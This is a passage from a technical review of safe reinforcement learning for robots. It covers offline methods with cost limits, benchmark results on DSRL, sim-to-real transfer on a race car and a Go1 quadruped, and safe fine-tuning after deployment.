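where Q_r and Q_c are the reward and cost estimates. Suppose the limit is 10. At the corner, a slow turn has an estimated cost of 4, a recorded fast turn 14, and an unrecorded spin 15 after the push. Only the slow turn passes its value back to earlier steps. Replacing the others with 0 works as a penalty because CPQ assumes that rewards are never negative.

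If the limit later drops to 3, the slow turn is no longer allowed either. But the reward critic has already included the slow turn's value in its estimate for every step that leads to the corner, so CPQ needs retraining, and changing the number in the final policy is not enough. COptiDICE (2022) also needs retraining, because it uses the limit as a fixed bound on expected cost when it estimates how much more or less often the best permitted policy would make each recorded move.

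### Giving the limit to the policy as an input

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which was designed for safety limits that change. CDT is a sequence model, the type of network behind language models, trained to predict the next action in a recorded run. Its inputs are the recent states and actions, along with the total reward and cost over the rest of the run. When CDT is used, an engineer sets these totals to the desired values, such as a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. After a step with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, they become 79 and 9.

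Some requests are impossible to meet. If the best recorded run with a cost of at most 5 earned a reward of 60, a model asked for a reward of 80 at a cost of 5 must miss one of the targets, and it might exceed the cost limit. To teach the model to give up reward instead, CDT adds copies of that best run to the log, labelled as if they had earned 80 at a cost of 5. On five simulated tasks, CDT's average cost was 0.72 times the limit with these copies and 1.54 times the limit without them.

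### Staying where safety can be kept

FISOR, the method of *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), classifies states as feasible or infeasible instead of using a budget. A state is feasible if some policy could avoid every violation from there on. If a serving robot rolling towards a diner is too close to brake in time, its state is infeasible, even though it has not touched anyone. FISOR seeks reward while staying in feasible states, but if the state is infeasible, it only tries to reduce the violation.

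Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, set out the calculation, which their own method, FOCAL, also uses. Each recorded state gets a hazard h of −1 if its cost is 0 and 25 if its cost is higher. A critic then learns from the target

(1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max(h(s), V_h(s′))

where V_h(s′) is close to the lowest hazard estimate among the recorded actions in the next state. An estimate of 0 or less counts as feasible. With γ = 0.99, a safe state just before a certain collision gets −0.01 + 24.75 = 24.74.

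The definition of feasibility allows no violations, but the learned estimate can count an action as feasible despite a small risk of one, because training averages over chance outcomes. For example, an action with a 3% chance of an immediate collision and no other danger gets a value of 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 24.74 = −0.23, so it counts as feasible.

FISOR's training does not use the safety limit, so its behaviour is the same under every limit. Tightening the limit requires no retraining, but relaxing it brings no extra reward. FISOR is slow because it generates actions with a diffusion model. In Keswani and colleagues' timing test on a simulated walker, it took about 18 milliseconds per step, including the simulation, and FOCAL took 1.4.

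### Switching policies to fit the remaining budget

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave the choice of limit until the robot is running. Their method, CAPS, trains one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost, with optional policies in between. The policies share most of their network. At each step, every policy proposes an action, and CAPS applies two rules:

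1. Keep the actions for which the cost so far plus Q_c(s, a) is within the limit.
2. Of these, take the one with the highest Q_r(s, a). If none is left, take the one with the lowest Q_c(s, a).

Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the run has already accumulated a cost of 6, which leaves 4. Three policies propose actions with estimated (reward, cost) pairs of (10, 6), (7, 3) and (4, 1). The first would exceed the remaining 4, so CAPS chooses the second. Without retraining, it would choose the third if the limit were 8 and the first if the limit were 12.

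If the cost critic underestimates by 40%, the second action's true cost is 3/0.6 = 5, which brings the expected total to 11 and breaks the limit. The same error in the reward estimates would not change which action is chosen, because 10, 7 and 4 stay in the same order when they all shrink by 40%. Choosing the highest reward requires only a correct ranking, but cost has to be compared with a fixed number. Liu, Guo and colleagues give this as a reason why offline methods are so often unsafe or too cautious.

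An engineer who knew about the error could shrink the remaining budget to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and CAPS would then take the third action. But the engineer couldn't work out the size of the error from the log alone. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise traces unsafe and overcautious policies largely to the difficulty of evaluating a policy with data from other policies. CAPS partly avoids this difficulty by estimating cost as if the cost-minimising policy takes over after the next action, so it can use one critic for all the proposals. When Chemingui and colleagues trained separate critics to evaluate each policy, the cost estimates were often over the limit, and CAPS kept falling back on the action with the lowest estimated cost.

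They also prove a guarantee for a perfect cost critic. If the limit is achievable, the expected cost of a run of T steps is at most

limit + T × ε

where ε is the largest difference in lowest achievable cost between two states that the same action could lead to. In a fully predictable environment ε is 0 and the limit holds. If chance can make a difference of only 0.1 per step, a run of 300 steps could still exceed the limit by 30.

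CAPS and CDT both require a running total of the costs incurred so far, so the robot must detect costs while it works. Motor effort is easy to measure, but the robot may not detect a light brush against someone's sleeve, and the method would then overestimate its remaining budget. FISOR needs costs only in the training log.

### How often the limits hold

DSRL, the standard benchmark for these methods, has 38 simulated tasks: 21 with small vehicles and legged robots from Safety-Gymnasium, 8 with balls, cars, drones and four-legged "ants", and 9 in a driving simulator. A method passes a task if its average cost over the test episodes, usually 20 for each of three training runs, is within the limit. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest return for the task and 1 the highest.

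The table combines tests from three papers. The results at a limit of 10 come from *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their method, QPT, combines the ideas of CDT and CAPS. A sequence model proposes actions for several reward and cost targets, and two critics pick the most rewarding action that fits the remaining budget. The other two sets of results come from the CAPS paper and from Chemingui and colleagues' 2025 paper on the O3SRL method. BC-Safe is behaviour cloning on only the recorded runs that stayed within the limit.

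| Method | Limit adjustable after training | Passed, average of three limits (of 38) | Passed, limit 10 (of 38) | Average reward, limit 10 | Passed, limit 5 (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | no | 7 | 14 | 0.31 | 1 |
| CPQ | no | 20 | 27 | 0.20 | 5 |
| BC-Safe | no | – | 37 | 0.41 | 1 |
| FISOR | no | – | 33 | 0.38 | 6 |
| O3SRL | no | – | – | – | 8 |
| CDT | yes | 19 | 23 | 0.51 | 2 |
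| CAPS | yes | 34 | 25 | 0.31 | 6 |
| QPT | yes | – | 38 | 0.53 | – |

A method can pass a task by staying within the safety limit and still perform it poorly. CPQ passed all nine driving tasks at a limit of 10, but its average reward there was −0.05, below the bottom of the scale. CDT earned much more reward than most of the others but broke the limit on 15 of the 38 tasks.

QPT has the best result, but Hu and colleagues chose which configuration to report after seeing the test results. They picked the one with the highest reward among those within the limit or, if none met the limit, the one with the lowest cost. That selection requires running the unsafe candidates too. The same procedure helped BC-Safe reach its 37 passes. BC-Safe passed all eight of the ball, car, drone and ant tasks at a limit of 10, but only one of them at a limit of 5 in the O3SRL paper. The stricter limit probably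 explains much of the drop, since it leaves fewer runs to copy.

O3SRL's eight passes at a limit of 5 come from a different way of setting the Lagrange multiplier. O3SRL picks the multiplier from five fixed values between 0 and 5 instead of adjusting it with an estimate of the policy's cost. During training, it changes the probability of picking each value based on how well the policy does with that value, and it trains the policy with TD3+BC on the reward minus the weighted cost. The limit is part of that calculation, so changing it requires a new training run.

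Averaging over training runs can also hide failures here, even when the score is perfect. In one drone task, O3SRL's cost averaged 0.68 times the limit over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, two of the runs must have had almost no cost and the third a cost of about twice the limit.

Results for the same method also differ between papers. At a limit of 5, FISOR failed the ball-running and drone-running tasks in the O3SRL paper but passed both in Keswani and colleagues' tests. Those tests covered 26 tasks with limits of 10 or 5, and only FISOR and FOCAL passed them all, while CDT passed 10. On the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks among them, the average reward was 0.33 for FISOR, 0.47 for FOCAL and 0.61 for CDT, but CDT's average cost was 3.65 times the limit. As Keswani and colleagues note, the safety scores measure average cost, so they don't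 show whether FISOR and FOCAL kept every state safe, as both methods are designed to do.

### Changing the limit without retraining

Most of these results come from testing each method at one limit. Chemingui and colleagues also ran CAPS and CDT at six settings without retraining them. The table shows how many of the 38 tasks each method passed, with CAPS built on IQL.

| Limit in Safety-Gymnasium | Limit in the other tasks | CAPS | CDT |
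|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 18 | 11 |
| 20 | 10 | 28 | 16 |
| 30 | 15 | 31 | 19 |
| 40 | 20 | 33 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 33 | 22 |
| 80 | 40 | 33 | 25 |

Relaxing the limit worked fairly well, but tightening it often failed. This isn't visible in the 34 passes that CAPS achieved in the earlier comparison, because each task's cost was averaged over three limits, so a cost well under the loosest limit can offset a violation of the strictest. Chemingui and colleagues call the results at the strictest limit reasonable because the benchmark's designers had higher limits in mind. However, once a robot starts working near people, users are more likely to ask for a stricter limit than a looser one.

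For sequence models such as CDT, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why rare targets are unreliable. They show that the gap between the requested and the achieved totals has an upper bound that grows in proportion to

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where H is the length of a run, ε measures how random the environment is, and α is the lowest probability, from any starting state, that the recorded behaviour hits the requested reward and cost. Take H = 100 and ε = 0.00001. If one recorded run in ten matches the request, the expression gives 1.2. If one in a thousand does, it gives about 100. The real gap may be smaller, but the theory no longer promises anything useful. A request for high reward at very low cost is often this rare.

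Bai and colleagues' own method, RCDT, gives more weight in training to runs that combine high reward with low cost, and adds a penalty on estimated cost. They report that, without retraining, it outperformed earlier methods at several limits, including strict ones. Hu and colleagues also varied the limit for a trained QPT policy. In two tasks where a robot has to reach buttons among hazards, QPT stayed within the limits, while CDT earned more reward but exceeded them.

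### Limits outside the data

SaFormer was an early test of limits stricter than anything in the log. Like QPT, it uses a sequence model to propose actions for a given limit and a critic to reject those that seem likely to exceed it. Zhang and colleagues limited the total torque at the joints to make the motors last longer. On the simulated two-legged cheetah, SaFormer met 11 of the 12 limits that were within the range of the data. It missed the strictest limit for the smallest log, in which only a tenth of the 202 runs had a total torque that low.

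Zhang and colleagues then removed that tenth from the log, trained again, and asked for limits at or below the lowest remaining cost.

| Requested limit | Average cost after offline training | Average cost after new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 4,046 | 3,656 |
| 3,750 | 4,088 | 3,691 |
| 3,800 | 4,139 | 3,722 |
| 3,850 | 4,163 | 3,785 |
| 3,900 | 4,164 | 3,837 |

After offline training, SaFormer met none of these limits. Its cost fell as the requested limit fell, but always stayed above it. Zhang and colleagues then ran the policy with a stricter requested limit each time, labelled each run with its actual cost, and added it to the log. After 200 new runs, more than the roughly 180 in the reduced log, the policy met all five limits.

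It is unclear whether later methods would do better on this test. The main experiments for CAPS, O3SRL, QPT and FOCAL use DSRL's standard logs without first removing the lowest-cost runs. O3SRL and FOCAL do well at strict limits, but O3SRL trains for each limit separately and FOCAL always aims for zero violations. CDT tested cost targets above the highest cost in the log, and the policy's actual cost levelled off and stayed below the target. This supports reusing one policy at limits looser than its data covers, but SaFormer's result remains the most direct evidence on stricter ones.

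SaFormer's remedy is also easier to accept for torque than for collisions. A cheetah that exceeds its torque limit by 9% while gathering new data wears its motors slightly more. If the cost counted contacts with people, the new runs would start with a policy known to touch people too often. The alternative is to record low-cost runs in advance. CDT's training data came from a safe online learner whose cost limit rose gradually, so the log included runs at many different costs. On a real robot, such a log would require slow, careful runs that earn little reward, and operators have no reason to record them unless they expect the limit to change.

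## Simulator-trained policies sent straight to a race car and a quadruped

A policy can also break an unchanged safety limit when the physics differs between training and deployment. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two real machines, a remote-controlled race car and a small four-legged robot (the Unitree Go1). Its policies learn by trial and error in a simulator and then run on the real robot without further training (zero-shot transfer), so SPiDR is not offline RL. It matters for offline RL because cost estimates learned from a simulated log also depend on the simulator's physics.

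### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomisation trains one policy in many versions of a simulator, each with different friction, mass or motor strength, so that the policy does not depend on any one version being accurate. Liu and colleagues used it to produce the A1's first walking controllers. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* traces the visual version to 2017, when a detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Later work randomised the physics too, and one project widened the ranges as the policy improved until a real robot hand could manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

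Engineers usually add a safety limit by requiring the average cost over all the simulators to stay within it. A policy with a cost of 2 in half of the simulators and 8 in the other half meets a limit of 5, but the real robot may behave like the simulators where the cost is 8.

The simulators may also share an error. In an example from As and colleagues, a robot chooses between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step. In every simulator, the first action reaches that state with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5, but the real probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. If the limit permits a probability of up to 0.6, training picks the first action because it earns more reward and appears to be just within the limit. In reality it breaks the limit, and only the second action is safe. Adding more simulators with the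 same error would not change the choice.

### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost

The size of the possible error has an upper bound:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + average of [γL/(1 − γ) × gap(s, a)]

Both averages are over the randomised simulators, and the second is also over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in them. The gap is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, which is the smallest average distance one set of outcomes would have to move to match the other. L limits how fast the expected future cost can change with the state.

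If γ = 0.99, L = 1 and the gap is 0.01 everywhere, one simulated step ends about 0.01 away from where the real step would, which changes the expected future cost by at most 0.01. The same error can occur at every step, and the discounted sum γ + γ² + γ³ + … is 99, so the extra term is 99 × 0.01 = 0.99. A policy with a simulated cost of 4.5 could therefore have a real cost of up to 5.49, which exceeds a limit of 5. To guarantee that the real cost stays within the limit, the simulated cost would have to be at most 4.01.

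The bound holds for any policy, including one learned offline from a simulated log. In that case, the cost critic's errors must be added to the bound, because it uses the policy's true cost in the simulator rather than the critic's estimate.

### Adding disagreement to the cost

Nobody knows the gap before the robot runs. SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", substitutes a quantity that the simulators can supply, which is how much they disagree. Training repeats these steps:

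1. Draw a batch of simulators with random physical parameters and run the policy in each.
2. At every step, give the same state and action to a further group of n simulators and record the next state that each one predicts.
3. Compute the variance of these predictions for each state variable and add the variances up to get v(s, a).
4. Replace the cost c with c + λv, where λ here sets the strength of the penalty and is not the Lagrange multiplier.
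5. Update the policy with any algorithm for constrained problems.

Suppose four simulators predict speeds of 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2 m/s and agree on everything else. The variance is 0.01, so with λ = 45, a setting that worked on the car, the penalty adds 0.45 to the step's cost. This resembles MOPO's uncertainty penalty, except that it applies to the cost instead of the reward, and the models are simulators instead of networks trained on logged data.

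In simulated tests on three robots, eight simulators per group were enough to keep the cost within the limit, and groups of up to 32 slowed training only slightly. Training took less than an hour on one graphics card.

A simpler alternative is to train with a stricter limit, such as 4.01 in the example above. On the real car, As and colleagues tried this with simulated limits of 7.5 and 0. The real cost fell but stayed too high, partly because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the limit of 0 even in simulation. A stricter limit also requires the same extra caution in every state, including those where the simulator is accurate.

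### Results on the car and the Go1

The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. The safety cost of hitting an obstacle was the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so harder hits had a higher cost. A motion-capture system tracked the car. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk forwards or sideways and to turn. Each step had a safety cost of 1 if any joint went beyond 75% of its limit. The researchers chose this cost because extreme joint angles can make the legs hit each other, which can cause falls or serious damage, and partly because the robot measures its joint angles reliably.

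The researchers trained policies from five random starting points and tested them in five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on both machines, while SPiDR's policies met it on both. The Go1 result was the same when they replaced the learning algorithm with PPO, which is common in robotics.

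On the car, SPiDR also did better at the task. The policies trained with plain randomisation drove fast and often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's slower ones did not. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to hardware, so reward alone gave no reason to prefer either. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, likewise warns against judging a transfer by task success alone.

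SPiDR completed all its Go1 trials without a fall, though a policy that falls in one run out of ten would still complete ten runs in a row without falling 35% of the time.

Only the first run on the real robot is zero-shot, because the final value of λ came from tests on the real robots. The recommended procedure is to measure the typical size of v in simulation, choose a range of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, and start on the real robot with the largest value. This first run is safe if the initial λ is large enough. Engineers then lower λ to recover performance until the cost measured on the real robot is close to the limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses SPiDR's cautious policies as starting points for further learning.

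In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) object that worst-case methods, in which they include SPiDR, can be too conservative and perform poorly. Their method estimates the real environment from the robot's first experiences and becomes less cautious as the estimate improves. The hardware results give their objection little support, though a less accurate simulator would need a larger penalty. As and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can keep a robot away from rewarding states that are actually safe.

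### Pessimism from a single simulator

The Go1 trials included a third method, RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty), introduced in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023). RAMU collects data in only one environment and approximates others by altering that data. For each recorded transition, it makes five altered copies by scaling the change in every state variable by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. It then computes the backup target for each copy and averages the targets, giving more weight to worse outcomes.

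With the paper's settings, the weights from worst target to best are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. If the five cost targets are 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2, the ordinary average is 5 and RAMU's weighted average is about 7.0. For rewards, the largest weight goes to the lowest target. Because RAMU alters recorded transitions, it could in principle work on a fixed log, although Queeney and Benosman trained their policies online.

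They tested it on five simulated tasks with a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, whose physics they changed after training.

| Training method | Policies within the limit | Average reward, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator, no protection | 51% | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong parameter varied | 55% | 1.02 |
| Domain randomisation, right parameter varied | 76% | 1.14 |
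| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 |
| Opponent that sometimes chooses the worst action | 82% | 1.05 |

Randomising a parameter other than the one that later changed was barely safer than not randomising at all. RAMU did well without information about which parameter would change, but a fifth of its policies still broke the limit. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) raised the share of safe cases to 87%, with slightly lower reward. It did this by guarding against the worst dynamics in a set, whereas RAMU guards against the worst weighting of many possible dynamics.

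On the real Go1, RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. As and colleagues think this is mainly because RAMU trained without domain randomisation, which a walking robot may need to stay upright at all. They used RAMU's default settings and did not try the two methods together, so the trial is weak evidence about how well RAMU handles cost.

### When every simulator omits the same effect

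SPiDR has a theorem that its policies meet the limit in reality if the penalty at each state and action is at least γL/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between any of the simulators and reality. SPiDR bases the penalty on disagreement between the simulators, which is only a proxy for that gap. If every simulator leaves out tyre slip, they can all predict the same path through a bend while the real car slides 0.1 metres wide. The disagreement and the penalty are then both 0, but with γ = 0.99 and L = 1 the theorem requires a penalty of at least 9.9.

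As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest gap is at most

C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where the C's do not depend on v, and ε limits how far reality and each simulator may differ from the average simulator. The last two terms shrink as the number of simulators n grows. The term C₂ε doesn't, and λv does not measure it. The proof also assumes that the predictions always have some minimum spread, which excludes the case where all the simulators agree. The researchers justify this by pointing to the noise in real systems, but noise in the real robot does not make the simulators disagree.

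The minimum spread also matters because v is a variance and the gap is a distance. If the simulators' predictions move ten times closer together, v becomes a hundred times smaller, so a λ that is large enough where they disagree strongly may be too small where they disagree slightly. The limit on L is also doubtful for real safety costs. On the Go1, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a joint threshold, so two almost identical states can have different costs, which strictly speaking breaks the assumption.

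A simulated version of the race-car task provides evidence against these doubts. Its training simulator used a simple car model that omitted the forces between tyres and ground, while the test simulator included those forces and a detailed motor. Only SPiDR met the limit, and RAMU, plain domain randomisation and training in a single simulator all broke it. Widening the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make plain randomisation safe.

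SPiDR probably succeeded because its simulators disagreed most in the situations where the missing effect was largest. The simulators differed in how strongly the car responds to the throttle, so they would disagree most when it accelerates hard. Penalizing hard acceleration slows the car, which makes it slide less. In a separate test with a pole balanced on a cart, disagreement did grow with the size of the command. If this explanation is right, the penalty would not protect a car crossing a patch of oil at low speed, because the simulators agree there and the penalty is small.

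The researchers also compared the total penalty with the actual difference in cost between the training and test simulators. The penalty was at least as large as the difference in all six simulated tasks, though with almost no margin for a walking humanoid. This check required measuring cost in the test simulator, and an engineer about to deploy a robot has no equivalent measurement.

### Testing a policy before it runs

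In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) tested SPiDR independently on three simulated tasks, with 20 training runs each. SPiDR stayed safe on all three, but they had to tune its penalty for each target environment. They also note that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and does not certify a particular policy on a particular machine.

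Their own method, Dejavu, does this with data recorded from a safe controller already in use. It multiplies each recorded cost by how much likelier the new policy is than the safe controller to take the recorded actions up to that point. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to take each of the first three actions, the cost at the third step is multiplied by 1.1³ ≈ 1.33. Dejavu uses these weighted costs to compute an upper confidence bound on the new policy's expected cost, and it deploys the policy only if the bound is within the limit. The settings used in the experiments kept the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy to at most 10% over any number of updates, however bad the simulator.

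Dejavu earned more reward than SPiDR in these tests, but it had a budget of 10 million target steps on each of the two robot tasks, or about 56 hours per task at 50 steps per second. SPiDR used no target data for training. Dejavu's new policy must also behave much like the old one, or the weights become too erratic for the test to pass. The guarantee assumes that the target's physics stays fixed, but motor wear would change it.

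### A guide that takes over after a violation

In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) transfer a "guide" policy whose only purpose is to keep another policy safe. The guide trains in the source environment, and a "student" then learns the actual task by trial and error in the target environment. Earlier work on this arrangement guaranteed safety only if the dynamics that matter for safety were the same in both, but Zubia and colleagues allow them to differ.

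The guide learns without a task reward. It earns a bonus for moving around so that it does not stand still, and it must keep its cost within a limit. Training disturbs its commands to prepare it for different physics. At a noise level of 0.29, for example, each command is 71% the guide's choice and 29% random noise. Other versions let an opponent choose the disturbance or reward the guide for varying its actions. In the target, the student acts until a run incurs its first cost, and the guide controls the rest of that run.

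The theory assumes that source and target have the same actions, that some mapping turns target states into source states without losing information relevant to safety, and that the possible target dynamics differ by no more than some finite amount. If the source's safety limit is also at least as strict as the target's, there is a distance δ such that any policy that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the source's is safe under all the possible target dynamics. However, δ is just the distance from the source dynamics to the farthest of those target dynamics. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that such a policy exists or how much noise would produce one.

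They tested the guides on a small simulated robot among hazards, with 64 combinations of mass and friction between 0.5 and 1.5 times their original values.

| Layout | Cost limit in training | Worst cost, no noise | Worst cost, noise 0.29 | Average cost, no noise | Average cost, noise 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard | 5 | 805.1 | 3.2 | 316.7 | 0.1 |
| 5 hazards | 8 | 862.6 | 95.7 | 268.6 | 18.1 |
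| 8 hazards and 8 movable vases | 25 | 536.9 | 859.0 | 89.3 | 168.2 |

Noise made the guide safe in the simplest layout, helped in the second and did harm in the third. Each result comes from a single batch of guides, so the table cannot show which noise level is best. In the two harder layouts, no guide of any type met its training limit under the worst combination.

For the full transfer, the researchers used the layout with five hazards and a robot with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction. With the noise-trained guide, the student stayed within the safety limit almost from the start of training and earned more reward early on than with an ordinary guide. The results were much weaker under the least favourable physics for that noise level. In the first round of training, the safety cost was 56% lower than without a guide for one type of student, but 86% higher for another, which chooses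 its actions partly at random.

So a guide that is safe on its own may be poor at rescuing a student, perhaps because the student leaves it in states the guide would never have entered itself. The handover rule also means the guide acts only after a violation. This is tolerable if the first violation is rolling through a marked zone, as in these simulations, but not if it is a collision with a person.

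## Safe policies that keep learning after deployment

A robot with a safe offline policy could keep training on data it gathers after deployment and correct errors it learned from its logged data. But this brings back the trial and error that offline learning avoids. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that once a policy starts collecting new data, it must meet the safety requirements of an online system, regardless of its earlier training.

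*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shows that fine-tuning an offline policy with a standard online algorithm can yield less reward than training online from scratch. In BallCircle, a simulated ball earns reward for rolling quickly around a circle and incurs costs outside two boundaries. The researchers trained a policy offline with CPQ, then continued with SAC-lag, an online algorithm that uses a Lagrange multiplier. The offline policy earned a reward of 166 at a cost of 11, within the safety limit of 20. After 100 fine-tuning updates, each based on three new episodes, the reward had fallen to 54.7 and the cost to 0. After 500 updates the reward was 176.6, less than the 241.7 that SAC-lag reached when it started from random networks.

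Direct fine-tuning failed in the opposite way when it started from BEAR-lag, a different offline algorithm. It ended with a reward of 440.2 and a cost of 100.0, five times the limit.

Fine-tuning can make a policy worse even without a safety limit. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the outcome varies with the algorithm, its settings and the environment. A safety limit adds a cost critic and a multiplier, and either can be wrong when fine-tuning begins.

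### The wrong price on cost

In one example of the Lagrange multiplier mismatch, the multiplier on BallCircle was about 1,500 after offline training with BEAR-lag, while SAC-lag needed only about 0.65. The two values come from different training problems. BEAR-lag also has to keep the policy close to the logged data, so changing the policy's behaviour probably takes a much larger multiplier.

Suppose an action adds 10 to the expected reward and 1 to the expected cost. Its net value is the reward minus the multiplier times the cost. At a multiplier of 0.65 this is 10 − 0.65 = 9.35, so training favours the action. At 1,500 it is −1,490. The policy then avoids almost any action that adds cost, although the limit allows a total of 20, and learning stalls. A multiplier of 0 causes violations, because an action that adds 1 to the reward and 10 to the cost then has a net value of 1, compared with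 −5.5 at 0.65.

The usual update corrects such errors slowly. With the paper's step size of 0.0001, a cost limit of 20 and a cost of 0, the multiplier falls by 0.002 per update, so it would take about 750,000 updates to fall from 1,500 to 0.65. Starting from 0 with a steady cost of 85, it would reach 0.65 after 100 updates. Those 100 updates are quick in a simulator, but they take 300 episodes at more than four times the cost limit.

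Resetting the multiplier by hand requires knowing the right value, which no theory reliably predicts. CPQ provides no initial value to adjust, because it enforces its limit by discarding actions instead of penalizing them through a multiplier.

### Realigning the value estimates

The critics cause a separate problem. CPQ raises the estimated cost of unrecorded actions, while most recorded steps in these logs have a cost of 0. The resulting cost estimates are near zero for familiar actions and high for unfamiliar ones, which keeps the policy close to the log even when a better policy would stay within the cost limit. Reward estimates have a similar problem. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) explains that conservative estimates can be far below the true values, so online training often has to raise them first.

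The first remedy of Chen and colleagues, value pre-alignment, retrains both critics on the old log before the robot collects any new data. The policy stays frozen and the pessimism is gone. The reward critic learns from the target

r + γ × [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

where a′ is an action that the offline policy π picks in the next state. The cost critic uses the same formula with c in place of r. The logarithm adds a bonus where the policy is unsure what to do, which raises the estimates of both reward and cost there. The researchers set α to 0.001 for reward and 0.0005 for cost.

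One test of the critics compared their ranking of actions by estimated value with the results of simulated runs. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. For recorded states and actions on BallCircle, realignment raised the correlation from −0.39 to 0.83 for reward and from 0.17 to 0.83 for cost. For random states and actions, the cost correlation rose from −0.25 to only 0.36. On CarRun, a task with a simulated car, the cost correlation reached only 0.13. The cost estimates therefore remained weak for the unfamiliar actions that fine-tuning is likely to try.

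A theorem in the paper limits the remaining error after K rounds of realignment to

√(Cε)/(1 − γ) + γᴷ × (initial error)

With γ = 0.99, less than 1% of the initial error remains after 500 rounds. The first term doesn't shrink with further rounds, because it depends on the error ε of each fit and on C, the largest ratio of how often any state and action occur under the offline policy to how often they occur in the log. If the policy makes some movement 100 times as often as it appears in the log, C is at least 100 and the term is at least ten times what it would be at C = 1. The bound averages over the offline policy's own behaviour, so it does not cover new movements that fine-tuning introduces.

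Realigned estimates for unrecorded actions tended to be too optimistic. Chen and colleagues consider this useful early in fine-tuning because it encourages exploration, but acknowledge that realignment alone can raise violations. When they combined it with the usual multiplier update, the cost took much longer to come down.

Realignment still benefits from the old critics. When Chen and colleagues started realignment from the old critics on BallCircle, the final policy had a reward of 603.9 and a cost of 19.8. When they trained new critics instead, it had a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51.0. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) re-evaluates offline policies without safety limits and does not use the old critics.

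### Adjusting the multiplier to the measured cost

The second remedy sets the multiplier with a PID controller, a device engineers use for jobs such as keeping an oven at a set temperature:

λ = max(0, K_p × violation + accumulated violations + K_d × recent rise in cost)

The violation is the measured cost minus the limit, smoothed over recent episodes. The middle term grows by K_i times the violation at each update, as λ does under the usual update rule. With illustrative gains of K_p = 0.01, K_i = 0.001 and K_d = 0.01, if the cost has just risen from 30 to 40 and the limit is 20, the terms are 0.2, 0.02 and 0.1. λ immediately jumps to 0.32, compared with 0.02 from the middle term alone.

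The gains also adapt. At each update, K_p and K_i change by the factor

1 + 0.05 × (average cost − limit) / average cost

and stay between a tenth and ten times their starting values. With fixed gains, the average cost was close to the limit but individual measurements often went far above it.

This rule relaxes control faster than it tightens it. When the average cost is above the limit, the fraction cannot exceed 1, so the gains grow by at most 5% per update. With an average cost of 2 and a limit of 20, the fraction is −9 and the gains shrink by 45%. Four such updates would take the gains to their minimum, and returning to their starting values would then take at least 47 updates. If the floor becomes slippery after a robot has worked safely for a while, the controller could be slow to react.

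Chen and colleagues combine both remedies in a method they call Marvel. The table shows reward and cost at the end of training, after 500 updates for the first four tasks and 4,000 for the others. The cost limit is 20 for every task.

| Task | Offline policy | Direct fine-tuning | Online from scratch | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0 / 11.0 | 176.6 / 18.5 | 241.7 / 10.9 | 603.9 / 19.8 |
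| BallRun | 262.0 / 3.0 | 132.2 / 23.0 | 315.2 / 5.6 | 306.6 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 265.0 / 14.0 | 141.6 / 24.1 | 115.2 / 12.7 | 341.3 / 19.5 |
| CarRun | 544.0 / 72.0 | 391.4 / 16.9 | 293.5 / 7.2 | 547.5 / 18.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 113.0 / 17.0 | 974.1 / 15.4 | 1074.3 / 28.8 | 1544.8 / 20.0 |
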